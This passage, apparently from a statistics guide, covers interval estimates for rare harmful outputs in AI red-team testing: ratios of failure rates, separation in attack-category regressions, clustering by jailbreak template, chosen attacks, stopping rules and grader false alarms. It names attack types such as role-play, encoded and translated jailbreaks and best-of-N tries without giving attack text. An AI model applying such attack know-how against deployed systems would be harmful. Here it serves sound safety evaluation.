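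Each method ranks all possible samples from lowest limit to highest. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) prove in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* that no other valid lower limit with the same ranking as Gaffke's can be higher for any sample. A better limit must therefore rank some samples differently, for instance by treating two half-harmful outputs as equivalent to one fully harmful output. The theorem applies to lower limits for nonnegative data without a fixed maximum, so it does not settle whether the same is true of upper limits on harm scores between 0 and 1.

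### Known score limits and independent attempts

The Gaffke interval requires a maximum score that the testers know in advance from the scoring scale, not from the largest score in the sample. Suppose the scale goes up to 1, but no output has ever scored above 0.5 and the analyst adds 0.5 as the worst case. After 300 harmless outputs, the upper limit would be 0.50% instead of 0.99%, but it would be valid only if no output can score above 0.5. A quantity with no maximum, such as financial damage in dollars, has no worst-case value to add, so this method gives no finite upper limit.

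The theorem by Vlassis and Thomas also requires the attempts to be independent and have the same average harm, though their scores can have different distributions. Drawing every attempt at random from the same population gives them a common average. Attacks from a fixed list, each tried once, may have different averages. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that the upper limit is rarely below the lowest average, not that it is rarely below the overall average.

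Related attempts, such as those that share a jailbreak template, violate independence and need the treatment described in a later section. Some competing tests, including *SymPol* and the likelihood-ratio test in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), use a weaker condition than independence. They require only that each observation's expected value, given all the others, stay within the hypothesized limit. Shared templates usually violate this condition too. If the other attempts with a template were harmless, the next one is more likely to be harmless, so its expected harmlessness rises above the overall average.

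## Ratios, regressions and other estimates that need at least one failure

Suppose testers make 300 attempts on each of two models. The older model fails four times and the newer one once, so the observed ratio of their failure rates is 4. The ordinary bootstrap can't give this ratio a finite upper limit, because about 37% of the newer model's resamples contain no failure and the denominator is then zero. Random weights keep the newer model's only failure in every draw, so every ratio is finite. The 95% percentile interval from these ratios runs from about 0.66 to 157.

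Random weights therefore allow the ratio to be computed in every draw, but this does not guarantee that the interval has the right coverage. The exact conditional method gives an interval of about 0.40 to 197, which extends further at both ends than the bootstrap interval.

### The ratio of two failure rates

In each draw, the older model's weighted failure rate is the sum of four exponential variables divided by the total of all 300. The newer model's rate is a single exponential variable divided by a similar total. The two totals nearly cancel, which leaves

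ratio ≈ (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄) / E₅.

The ratio of two averages of exponential variables follows an F distribution, whose two parameters are twice the number of variables in each average. The numerator here is four times an average of four variables, so

ratio ≈ 4 × F(8, 2).

The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of F(8, 2) are 0.165 and 39.4. Multiplying them by 4 gives the limits of 0.66 and 157.

The exact conditional method, used earlier for nine failures split six to three, treats the total number of failures as fixed. Each failure comes from the older model with probability r/(1 + r), where r is the true ratio. For 4 out of 5 failures, the exact interval for this probability is 28.4% to 99.5%, which converts to an interval for r of 0.40 to 197. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* applies the same calculation to infections in vaccine trials.

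The exact limits can also be written with F quantiles. If the older model fails x times and the newer one y times, they are:

- lower limit: x/(y + 1) × the 2.5% quantile of F(2x, 2(y + 1))
- upper limit: (x + 1)/y × the 97.5% quantile of F(2(x + 1), 2y)

Random weights use x/y and F(2x, 2y) for both limits. They would therefore give the exact upper limit if one artificial failure were added to the older model, and the exact lower limit if one were added to the newer model. This is the added worst-case observation from the previous section, applied to whichever model makes the ratio more extreme. If the models had different numbers of attempts, both limits would need to be multiplied by the newer model's number and divided by the older model's.

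Other methods give very different upper limits for the same five failures.

| 95% interval for the ratio, 4 failures against 1 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap, percentile | 0.50 | infinite |
| Random weights, percentile | 0.66 | 157 |
| Random weights, bias-corrected | 0.42 | 58 |
| Normal approximation for the log ratio, half a failure added to each count | 0.47 | 19 |
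| Mid-P | 0.50 | 99 |
| Exact conditional | 0.40 | 197 |

All six intervals include 1, so none of them shows that the newer model is safer. The upper limits differ so much because they depend on how low the newer model's rate could be, and a single failure gives little information about that. Bias correction raised the upper limit for a single rate, but here it lowers the upper limit and moves it further from the exact one.

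The mid-P interval modifies the exact interval by counting only half the probability of the observed result. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, compared such methods for physics experiments, which often need the ratio of two small counts. They found that the exact method covers the true ratio more often than its nominal level, and they recommend it when coverage must be guaranteed. They report excellent average coverage for mid-P, although it doesn't guarantee the nominal level.

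The differences matter when testers want to know whether one model is safer than another. When both models have the same failure rate and 3 expected failures each, the exact interval wrongly excludes a ratio of 1 in 1.2% of comparisons, the mid-P interval in 3.0%, and the random-weight interval in about 12.6%. Most of the random-weight errors (9.5 of the 12.6 percentage points) occur when exactly one model has no failures, which makes every weighted ratio zero or infinite.

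Random-weight intervals can also mislead when both models fail. If the older model fails six times and the newer one once, the random-weight interval for the ratio of the older model's failure rate to the newer one's starts at 1.18, which suggests an improvement. The exact interval starts at 0.73 and so includes 1, the value for equally safe models. If two equally safe models had seven failures between them, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time.

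If the newer model never fails, the exact upper limit on the ratio is correctly infinite, because the data do not rule out its failure rate being arbitrarily close to zero. The lower limit is still informative, at 0.66 for four failures against none. If neither model fails, Cousins and colleagues consider zero to infinity the only sensible interval, since the data contain no information about the ratio.

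None of these intervals shows whether the two rates are comparable. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is meaningful if the rates are coherent as measures of the same concept and each is a valid measurement of it. A judge that misses harmful output from only one of the models would distort the ratio, however the testers computed the interval.

### Aircraft engines with six failures

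Xu and colleagues' examples come from reliability engineering and finance, but the statistical problem is the same. In their main example, 6 of 1,703 aircraft engines had failed because of a bearing part, and the other 1,697 were still running. They fitted a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter describes how the risk of failure changes with age. A shape of 1 means the risk is constant, and a higher value means it rises with age.

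The estimated shape parameter was 2.03. Estimating it requires at least one engine that failed and another that ran longer, so a resample without failures has no estimate. With a single failure, an estimate exists, but the software may not find it. Xu and colleagues calculate that 1.7% of ordinary resamples contain at most one failure. In their run, 36 resamples gave extremely large estimates.

| 95% interval for the Weibull shape | Lower limit | Upper limit |
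|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.24 | 5.67 |
| Ordinary bootstrap, bias-corrected | 1.04 | 6.54 |
| Random weights, bias-corrected | 1.19 | 4.40 |

Random weights lower the upper limit from 6.54 to 4.40. The two 50% bootstrap intervals are almost the same (1.57 to 2.67 and 1.63 to 2.64), so the improvement is mostly in the tails, where the failed fits were.

Xu and colleagues consider an upper limit of 4.40 consistent with experience of metal fatigue, and a likelihood-based interval ends even lower, at 3.58. Both facts make the shorter interval plausible. But nobody knows the true shape for these engines, so we can't tell from this example how often such an interval would contain it.

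They also describe 1,940 rocket motors with three launch failures at unknown ages. Ordinary resampling did not work properly on these data, but random weights gave an estimate every time.

### A business category with one default

Xu and colleagues' logistic regression is closer to a red-team analysis. They used two financial measures and eight business categories to model which of 5,509 companies defaulted between August 2007 and March 2008. Forty-nine companies defaulted, including only one of the 80 construction companies.

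| 95% interval for the coefficient | Ordinary bootstrap | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | −12.67 to 3.33 | −2.90 to 1.69 |
| Distance to default, a measure of financial health | −1.82 to −1.09 | −1.81 to −1.09 |

The construction coefficient was −0.32 in the original data. About 37% of resamples leave out the only construction default, and in those the best-fitting coefficient is minus infinity, so the software stops at some large negative number. A coefficient of −12.67 would multiply the odds of default by about three millionths, but that figure depends on when the software stopped, not on the companies. Even the 50% interval from the ordinary bootstrap starts at −11.85.

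The coefficient for distance to default depends on all 49 defaults, and resampling never removes all of them, so resampling and random weights give almost the same interval. Random weights help only with coefficients that depend on very few failures, but a regression can have several such coefficients even when it has plenty of failures overall.

### Estimates in every draw without better coverage

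Xu and colleagues' simulation of Weibull lifetimes, described earlier, does measure coverage. Its 88 settings combine eight failure probabilities, from 1% to 90%, with eleven expected numbers of failures, from 5 to 100.

The random-weight bootstrap gave an estimate every time, but its intervals covered the true shape about as often as the ordinary bootstrap's did. Coverage of one-sided 95% lower limits was close to 95% even with about 5 expected failures. Coverage of upper limits was too low with 10 or fewer expected failures and came close to 95% only with more than 20. The probability of failure made little difference, so a larger dataset with the same number of failures would not have helped.

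Xu and colleagues compared random weights with an ordinary bootstrap that discards resamples yielding no estimate. They also excluded whole datasets that yielded no estimate, but this can hardly explain their results, because fewer than 1% of datasets contain no failure when 5 are expected. With 3 expected failures, the exclusion would remove about 5% of datasets. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* found that dropping about that share of unusable datasets from a simulation of logistic regression greatly changed the apparent bias and interval width.

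For small samples, Xu and colleagues suggest other methods, such as likelihood-ratio intervals calibrated by simulation. They recommend random weights as a safer general replacement for ordinary resampling, and their results support that recommendation as far as estimability is concerned. The engine and construction intervals are narrower because the failed fits are gone, but the simulation gives no reason to expect them to contain the true value more often.

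### Attack categories in which nothing failed

A red-team regression uses attack categories instead of business categories. Suppose testers make 100 attempts in each of three categories. Role-play attacks succeed four times, encoded attacks once and translated attacks never. With role-play as the reference category, the coefficient for encoded attacks is the logarithm of (1/99)/(4/96), or −1.42, and the coefficient for translated attacks is minus infinity.

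Random weights give encoded attacks a finite coefficient in every draw, but translated attacks never get one because their weighted failure count is always zero. Software may still print a large negative number for translated attacks, which can be mistaken for an estimate.

Statisticians call this problem separation. The data are separated if some combination of the features, such as attack category and prompt length, is at least zero for every failure, at most zero for every harmless attempt, and nonzero for at least one attempt. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) cite a 1984 theorem by Albert and Anderson that logistic regression has an infinite estimate exactly when the data are separated.

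Positive weights neither create nor remove separation, because its definition does not involve them. Lowering the coefficient for translated attacks makes every harmless translated attempt more probable and leaves the other attempts unchanged. This remains true when each attempt's contribution is multiplied by a positive number, so no finite coefficient is best. Ordinary resampling cannot remove separation either, but it can create it by dropping a category's only failure.

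Separation is almost unavoidable when failures are few. With three failures and four attack categories, at least one category has no failures. If five failures fall at random across five equally large and equally vulnerable categories, at least one category has none 96% of the time. With ten failures, this happens 48% of the time. A category with no failures is therefore weak evidence that the model resists that kind of attack.

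Standard software may not warn the user when an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of basketball teams from 262 games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs, so the correct estimate for the team was minus infinity. R reported −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97 and gave no warning. Taken at face value, these numbers show no significant difference between the 76ers and the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. In a red-team regression, a category with no failures would also appear no different from the worst category.

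Even when a category has no failures, the data limit its failure rate. For 100 translated attempts with no failures, the exact two-sided interval is 0% to 3.6%. The exact conditional interval for the ratio of the translated rate to the role-play rate is 0 to 1.5, so the two rates could be equal. Testers can get the same upper limit for the translated rate by adding one artificial translated failure before weighting. In a regression with several features, they would also have to choose that failure's other features. The theorem behind the Gaffke interval also covers only averages, not regression coefficients.

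### Firth's penalized likelihood

A standard remedy for separation, proposed by the statistician David Firth in 1993, adds a penalty to the log-likelihood:

penalized log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ log |I(β)|.

Here |I(β)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix for the coefficients β. It goes to zero as any coefficient goes to infinity, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity and rules out infinite estimates. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the estimates are finite as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others.

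In a regression with attack category as the only feature, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a harmless attempt to each category. The estimated rate for translated attacks becomes 0.5/101, or 0.5%, and their coefficient becomes −2.24.

The added half failures also inflate the estimated rates. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, give an approximate formula for the average predicted rate:

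(k + (m + 1)/2) / (N + m + 1),

where k is the number of failures, N the number of attempts and m the number of features. The three attack categories need two features, so five failures in 300 attempts give an average of 6.5/303, or 2.1%, compared with an observed rate of 1.7%. With ten categories, the penalty would add as many failures as the testers observed and nearly double the average rate.

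Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026), in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, simulated studies of rare diseases. With 2,500 patients, an event rate of 0.5% and correlated patient characteristics, Firth's method overestimated the average risk by 50% to 95%. Its estimates of risk differences between groups were similarly biased, but the logarithm of the risk ratio was off by at most about 3%. Firth's method is therefore better for estimating the ratio of two categories' failure rates than for estimating the rates themselves or the difference between them.

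Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections that make the average predicted rate equal the observed rate. The simpler one, FLIC, keeps Firth's coefficients and re-estimates only the intercept, which sets the overall level of risk. The other, FLAC, adds a feature that marks which observations are artificial. Both had smaller errors than Firth's method in the simulations by Hashibe and colleagues.

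Firth's method gives a finite estimate, but reweighting the attempts does not give a suitable interval around it. The method adds the same half failure to the translated category in every draw, so the estimated rate barely changes. The resulting 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 0.6%, while the exact upper limit is 3.6%. The usual alternative is a profile interval, which contains all the values that do not reduce the penalized likelihood too much. For translated attacks, it runs from 0.004% to 3.3%.

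Profile intervals performed well on average in the simulations in *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019), which covered 72 settings with 80 to 500 observations and event rates of 10% or 25%. Average coverage was 96.0% at the lower event rate and 95.5% at the higher one. But with 80 observations and a 10% event rate, or 8 expected events, the method detected a real effect only about 5% of the time, even when the effect multiplied the odds by 16. Finding no difference between attack categories after five or eight failures is therefore very weak evidence that the categories are equally dangerous.

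Coverage also fails for extreme effects. A fixed set of attempts can produce only a finite number of datasets, and each gives a finite interval. Kosmidis and Firth point out that a true coefficient large enough in magnitude lies outside every one of these intervals, whatever the nominal confidence level. If translated attacks almost never worked, the interval for their coefficient would stop short of the true value, and the attacks would look more dangerous than they are.

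Testers might instead keep trying translated attacks until one succeeds. Šinkovec and colleagues tested this strategy by adding observations until the separation disappeared. Depending on the setting, this took on average up to 11.8 times as many observations as the original sample. After accounting for the extra observations, Firth's method on the original data was more efficient in all but four settings.

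More data can correct a misleading zero. In one example, a study of bird parasites found none in 17 seed-eating birds. After the researchers collected more data, 2 of 30 had parasites.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the failure rate in an empty category using information from the others. It assumes that the categories' log odds of failure come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates that distribution along with the individual rates. This pulls each category's estimate toward the overall average, and categories with little information move the most.

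*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a model of this type to analyze 22,500 simulated attacks on five language models, allowing the baseline success rate to vary by type of risk, instruction template and target model. That many attacks made it possible to estimate how much these groups differed, but five failures in 300 attempts provide almost no information about those differences.

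Variation between categories determines how strongly the model pulls their estimates together. The table shows the estimated rates for the three attack categories. The hierarchical rows fix the center of the distribution at the overall observed log odds and use three assumed values for its standard deviation.

| Method | Role-play | Encoded | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
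| Firth | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Firth with intercept correction (FLIC) | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Hierarchical, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Hierarchical, standard deviation 1 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Hierarchical, standard deviation 2 | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Lowering the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 triples the estimate for translated attacks, although the data are the same. Estimating the standard deviation from the data does not reliably solve this. If the five failures had been split 2, 2 and 1, the categories would differ less than they usually would by chance alone. A maximum likelihood fit would then set the standard deviation to zero and give every category the same rate. A Bayesian analysis can average over many possible standard deviations, but with so few failures the result would depend heavily on the prior.

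Ridge regression, another common penalty, works similarly. It is equivalent to giving each coefficient a mean-zero normal prior, and the strength of the penalty determines the prior's variance (*Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*, 2020).

In simulations by Puhr and colleagues, ridge regression had the smallest errors in predicted risk in all but one of the settings with ten features, but its confidence intervals were less reliable. They covered the true coefficients too often when the features had no effect (up to 99.7% of the time) and too rarely when effects were moderate or large. The other methods, including Firth's, had coverage between 93.9% and 96%. Every setting had more than 20 expected events, and Puhr and colleagues excluded the few separated datasets, so these figures may be too optimistic for a regression on five failures.

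Pooling is reasonable if testers have no particular reason to expect one category to differ from the rest. It is harder to defend for a new attack that the model's safety training never covered, because results from older attacks would pull the new attack's estimate down. A hierarchical estimate of 0.8% for translated attacks comes mostly from role-play and encoded attacks, so testers who report it should also give the exact upper limit of 3.6%, which uses only the 100 translated attempts.

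## Related attempts, chosen attacks and grading errors

All the intervals so far, including the exact one, assume the attempts are independent, but attempts that share a jailbreak template usually aren't. A template that gets past the model's refusals for one harmful request will often work for others, so the second and third harmful outputs it elicits partly repeat the information in the first.

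Suppose testers draw 30 templates at random, make 10 attempts with each, and see 3 failures. The observed failure rate is 1% whether the failures come from one template or three, but they are weaker evidence about the true rate if they all come from one. In that case, the template works fairly often, and another draw of 30 could easily include none like it or two. If the failures come from three different templates, about one template in ten works occasionally.

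Reusing attack templates across attempts can greatly reduce an interval's coverage. Suppose one template in 30 succeeds on 30% of attempts and the others never succeed, so the true failure rate is 1%. If attempts were independent, 4.9% of evaluations would have no failures. With these templates, 37% have none, nearly always because the testers drew no template that works. When there are no failures, the one-sided exact upper limit is 0.99%, just below the true rate. A limit with guaranteed 95% coverage for independent attempts therefore has 63% coverage here.

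### One weight per cluster

A cluster is a group of attempts whose outcomes are related. The attempts may share a template, repeat the same prompt, or paraphrase or translate the same request. Random weighting should draw one weight for each independently drawn cluster and apply it to all the attempts in that cluster. Greifer's *fwb* package has an option for this.

In the example with one failing template, that template's average is 30% and the other 29 averages are zero. The weighted failure rate is therefore 0.3 times the failing template's share of the total weight, and that share follows a Beta(1, 29) distribution. The table compares the resulting two-sided 95% interval with two others.

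| Method | All 3 failures from one template | 3 failures from three templates |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights on attempts | 0.21% to 2.40% | 0.21% to 2.40% |
| Random weights on templates | 0.03% to 3.58% | 0.22% to 2.28% |
| Gaffke interval on template averages | 0.03% to 12.6% | 0.21% to 12.5% |

Weighting attempts gives the same interval in both columns because it doesn't account for which template produced each failure. Weighting templates gives an interval about 60% wider when one template produced all the failures, because the result then depends only on that template's weight.

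If failures are spread unevenly, testers can compute an effective number of failing clusters by squaring the total number of failures and dividing by the sum of the squared counts per cluster. With templates as clusters, three failures in one template give 9/9, or 1. Two failures in one template and one in another give 9/5, or 1.8, and one failure in each of three templates gives 9/3, or 3. When clusters are equal in size and failures are rare, the standard deviation of the weighted rate is roughly the observed rate divided by the square root of the effective number.

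The Gaffke interval's upper limit is much higher because the method adds an artificial template on which every attempt fails. Template weights assume that no template is worse than the worst one observed, which failed 30% of the time. The artificial template accounts for most of the Gaffke limit, which would be 11.6% even with no observed failures. If 11.6% of templates broke the model every time, a draw of 30 would miss all of them in 2.5% of evaluations, however many attempts the testers made with each one. Testing more templates would lower the limit far more than making more attempts per template. With 300 templates, one attempt each and 3 failures, the upper limit is 2.89%.

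The 12.6% limit is valid however outcomes within a template are related, but many testers will find it too cautious to be useful. The template-weighted limit of 3.6% is easier to use but has no coverage guarantee. It also has the zero-failure problem, since every weighted rate is zero if no drawn template works.

Whether templates count as clusters depends on the question. If the testers care only about these 30 templates and draw a new request for each attempt, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty, and the exact interval for 300 attempts is reasonable. Template weights are useful when the testers want to draw conclusions about a larger population of templates that these 30 came from.

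### Adjusting the standard error and the exact interval

Survey statisticians have long dealt with related observations, because households in the same neighborhood resemble each other. They measure the loss of information with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent observations. For clusters of m attempts with correlation ρ between outcomes in the same cluster,

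design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Kaur calculates that a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 with 10 attempts per cluster and 3.4 with 25. The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect, so at a design effect of 1.9, 300 attempts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model evaluations. The calculation adds up each cluster's deviations from the overall average before squaring the total, so failures that occur together in a cluster increase the standard error. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on a mathematics test with each question translated into several languages. Miller also advises evaluators to report the number of clusters.

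For the example with one failing template, accounting for clustering raises the standard error from 0.57 to 0.98 percentage points. The 95% interval becomes −0.93% to 2.93%. Its lower limit is impossible, and its upper limit is close to the exact one for independent attempts. The formula relies on the central limit theorem across clusters, and one failing cluster is far too few for that approximation.

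Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, instead modify the exact interval. For 3 failures from one of the 30 templates, the calculation is:

1. Estimate the standard error from the variation among the 30 template averages. Dividing by 29 instead of 30 in the sample variance makes it 1.00 percentage points.
2. Compare its square with the variance for independent attempts. The design effect is 3.03.
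3. Divide the 300 attempts by 3.03 to get an effective sample size of 99, with 0.99 failures.
4. Reduce this further because only 30 templates were available to estimate the variance. A ratio of squared t quantiles lowers it to about 92 attempts and 0.92 failures.
5. Put these numbers into the beta formulas for the exact interval.

The resulting interval is 0.02% to 5.8%. If the failures came from three templates, it would be 0.20% to 2.9%. Kaur objects that the exact interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, and that 92 effective attempts don't fit that definition. Kaur recommends modeling the dependence directly.

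Simulations only partly support the adjustment. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, drew 10,000 samples in each of 648 settings. When they used the true effective sample size, the adjusted intervals other than the normal approximation performed well. When they estimated it from clustered data, coverage was too low for every interval, especially with few expected successes. Estimating the correlation within clusters from a simple model of the population helped, but low coverage remained common with clusters of seven and high correlation.

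These problems would probably be worse for rare failures. The lowest rate in these simulations was 5%, and Franco and colleagues excluded samples with an estimated variance of zero, which includes every sample without a success. Dean and Pagano used a design closer to the example in *Evaluating Confidence Interval Methods for Binomial Proportions in Clustered Surveys* (2015), modeled on immunization surveys with 30 clusters of seven. The adjusted exact interval was one of the two best methods for rates below 10% and high correlation within clusters.

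The adjustment has no effect when testers see only one failure in 300 attempts, which is when they need it most. A single failure cannot occur together with another, so the usual estimate of the correlation is zero. The formula then treats the attempts as independent, even if the template that produced the failure would have failed half the time in a longer test.

Existing software for these methods includes *svyciprop*, an R function that computes intervals for proportions from clustered surveys, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes clustered standard errors for repeated answers to the same question. Some recent language-model studies resample whole clusters. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) resamples sentence templates and then the prompts within them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole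 questions because paraphrases of a question are related. It cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Models of how templates differ

Kaur recommends a direct approach, the beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate and assumes these rates come from a beta distribution. The correlation ρ describes how much the rates differ. When ρ is 0, all templates have the same rate, and when ρ is 1, each template fails either always or never.

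When no attempt fails, the data contain no information about ρ, so the testers must assume a value. This table gives the one-sided 95% upper limit for 30 templates with 10 harmless attempts each.

| Assumed correlation | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.5% |

The last row is also the one-sided Gaffke limit on template averages. A correlation estimated from earlier, larger evaluations could justify a lower limit, provided the new templates vary in the same way.

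The hierarchical model by Feffer and colleagues uses thousands of simulated attacks to estimate how much templates differ. The example here has only three failures, all from one template, and these cannot give a reliable estimate. The usual estimate of ρ in the example is 0.22, but it depends entirely on the results from that one template.

A simpler Bayesian method avoids estimating the variation, but its estimates depend heavily on the priors when failures are rare. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt its own beta distribution, with independent priors. If testers applied this to the 30 templates with uniform priors, the priors would add 30 artificial failures to the 3 real ones, and the estimated average failure rate would be 9.2%, compared with an observed 1%. To avoid this, the testers would have to put most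 of the priors' probability near zero, and the estimate would then depend on how close to zero they put it.

### Attacks chosen because they work

Cluster weights account for chance variation in which templates the testers drew, provided the draw was random. Red teams often choose attacks that worked before, and no interval can correct for that selection without a model of how the teams chose.

Suppose every attack template has a true success rate of 1%. The testers try 300 templates ten times each and keep the roughly 29 that succeeded at least once. The observed success rate among those templates averages 10.5%, although new attempts with them would succeed 1% of the time. Testers can avoid this error by discarding the attempts they used for selection and testing the chosen templates again. The new rate is valid for the chosen templates but doesn't directly measure the success rate of the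 ones they dropped.

For adaptive attacks, the unit of analysis should be the whole campaign rather than the single message. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are neither independent nor alike. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Random weighting therefore assigns one weight to each campaign. Ten campaigns with no success give a one-sided upper limit of 26% on the campaign success rate, even if they contained a thousand messages.

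Some attacks also succeed more often simply because they get more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a competitor. The study picked the best of 392 responses per request for its own method but gave the competitor only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

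Clustering affects these repeated-try rates too. If every template has a 1% failure rate, 50 tries with a randomly chosen template succeed at least once 39% of the time. If one template in 30 fails 30% of the time and the rest never do, 50 tries succeed at least once 3.3% of the time. The single-try rate is 1% in both cases, so converting an interval for it into one for repeated attacks requires knowing how failure rates differ between templates.

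### Stopping at a success or at a good result

Testers who stop at the first successful attack and report one divided by the number of attempts overestimate the failure rate on average. If the true rate is 1%, their estimate averages 4.7%, because a success in the first few attempts gives a very high estimate.

An interval can account for the stopping rule if the testers fixed it in advance. If they continue until the x-th failure, the last attempt is always a failure, and the first n − 1 attempts contain x − 1 failures. The exact upper limit under this rule comes from Beta(x, n − x), which is also the random-weight distribution. The random-weight upper limit therefore has full nominal coverage under this rule, although it is too low when the number of attempts is fixed. It no longer has full nominal coverage if the testers also stop after a maximum number of attempts.

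Stopping separately for each template pushes the estimated rate down instead. Suppose one of 30 templates produces a harmful output 30% of the time, the others never do, and testers leave a template after its first harmful output or after ten attempts. On average, they make 3.2 attempts with the template that produces harmful outputs and ten with each of the others. Expected harmful outputs divided by expected attempts is 0.33%, one third of the true rate when all templates count equally. Averaging the template rates doesn't solve this, because the stopping rule distorts each template's estimate.

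A more tempting rule is to keep testing until the result looks acceptable. Suppose a developer needs a one-sided 95% upper limit below 1%. Zero failures in 299 attempts would be enough, as would one failure in 473 or two in 628. If testers check at all three points and stop as soon as the model passes, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes 9.3% of the time, nearly twice the intended 5%.

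Kher and colleagues choose each prompt based on the results so far. They note that their posterior remains valid under this adaptive selection, whereas common frequentist intervals assume a fixed sample size. That validity depends on the prior and the statistical model, and it does not guarantee coverage over repeated evaluations. Adaptive selection saved little on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the language model they tested treated nearly all 100 prompts the same way.

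### An attack mix unlike real use

Even a random sample of attacks represents only the population it came from. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption connects the test to deployed use. All the harmful behavior could occur on prompts that are rare in the test and common in practice.

Kaur compared two standard attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with.

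If testers know how common each kind of attack is in practice, they can weight its rate of harmful outputs accordingly. This works only for the kinds they tested, and rare kinds may have too few attempts to give a useful limit.

Some benchmarks also contain harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study and judged that for only one of them would complying clearly violate the relevant company policy. High success rates on harmless prompts don't show that a model is unsafe.

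### False alarms among rare failures

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes a survey of jailbreak graders that found no consensus on how to judge success. Even with an agreed definition, graders make mistakes, and small error rates matter a great deal when failures are rare.

Let d be the share of harmful outputs that the grader detects and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected share of flagged outputs as

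flagged share = d × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose f is 0.5%. In 300 attempts with few or no real failures, the grader reports about 1.5 false failures on average. If the model never produces harmful output, the grader would still report at least one failure in 78% of evaluations and at least three in 19%. The next table also assumes that the grader detects 90% of harmful outputs.

| True failure rate | Expected flagged share | Share of flags that are false |
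|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 85% |
| 0 | 0.50% | 100% |

At a true rate of 1%, this grader is right 99.4% of the time, so high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of the failure rate. Random weights don't correct grading errors, because they keep false failures in every draw along with real ones.

Grading errors can also distort comparisons between models, because graders can make different errors on different models. If two models both have a true failure rate of 0.1%, but the grader wrongly flags 0.2% of one model's harmless outputs and 1% of the other's, the second model will appear to fail nearly four times as often. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for harm, an error that was rare for other models. They also note that attacks built from strings of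 nonsense may cause more false alarms, because they produce confused outputs that graders misread. If so, false failures form clusters too.

### Correction with a hand-labelled sample

If the testers know d and f, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (flagged share − f) / (d − f).

With 3 flags in 300 attempts, a d of 90% and an f of 0.5%, the corrected rate is 0.56%. With one flag, the corrected rate is negative, so the testers would report zero.

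Testers estimate d and f by comparing the grader with human labels, so these estimates are uncertain too. If the grader wrongly flags 1 of 200 outputs that people judged harmless, the exact interval for f is 0.01% to 2.8%. The flagged share in the evaluation, 1%, falls within that interval, so all three flags could be false. Estimating d requires harmful outputs, which are scarce. If the grader catches 18 of 20, the interval for d is 68% to 99%.

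A corrected interval has to account for all these sources of uncertainty. Testers could draw separate random weights for the evaluation and the hand-labelled sample, and recompute the corrected rate for each draw. But if the grader made no mistakes in the labelled sample, its weighted error rate would be zero in every draw, so this method would miss the uncertainty in the correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues on adjusting for an AI judge's errors when testers want to show that a model's failure rate is within a set limit.

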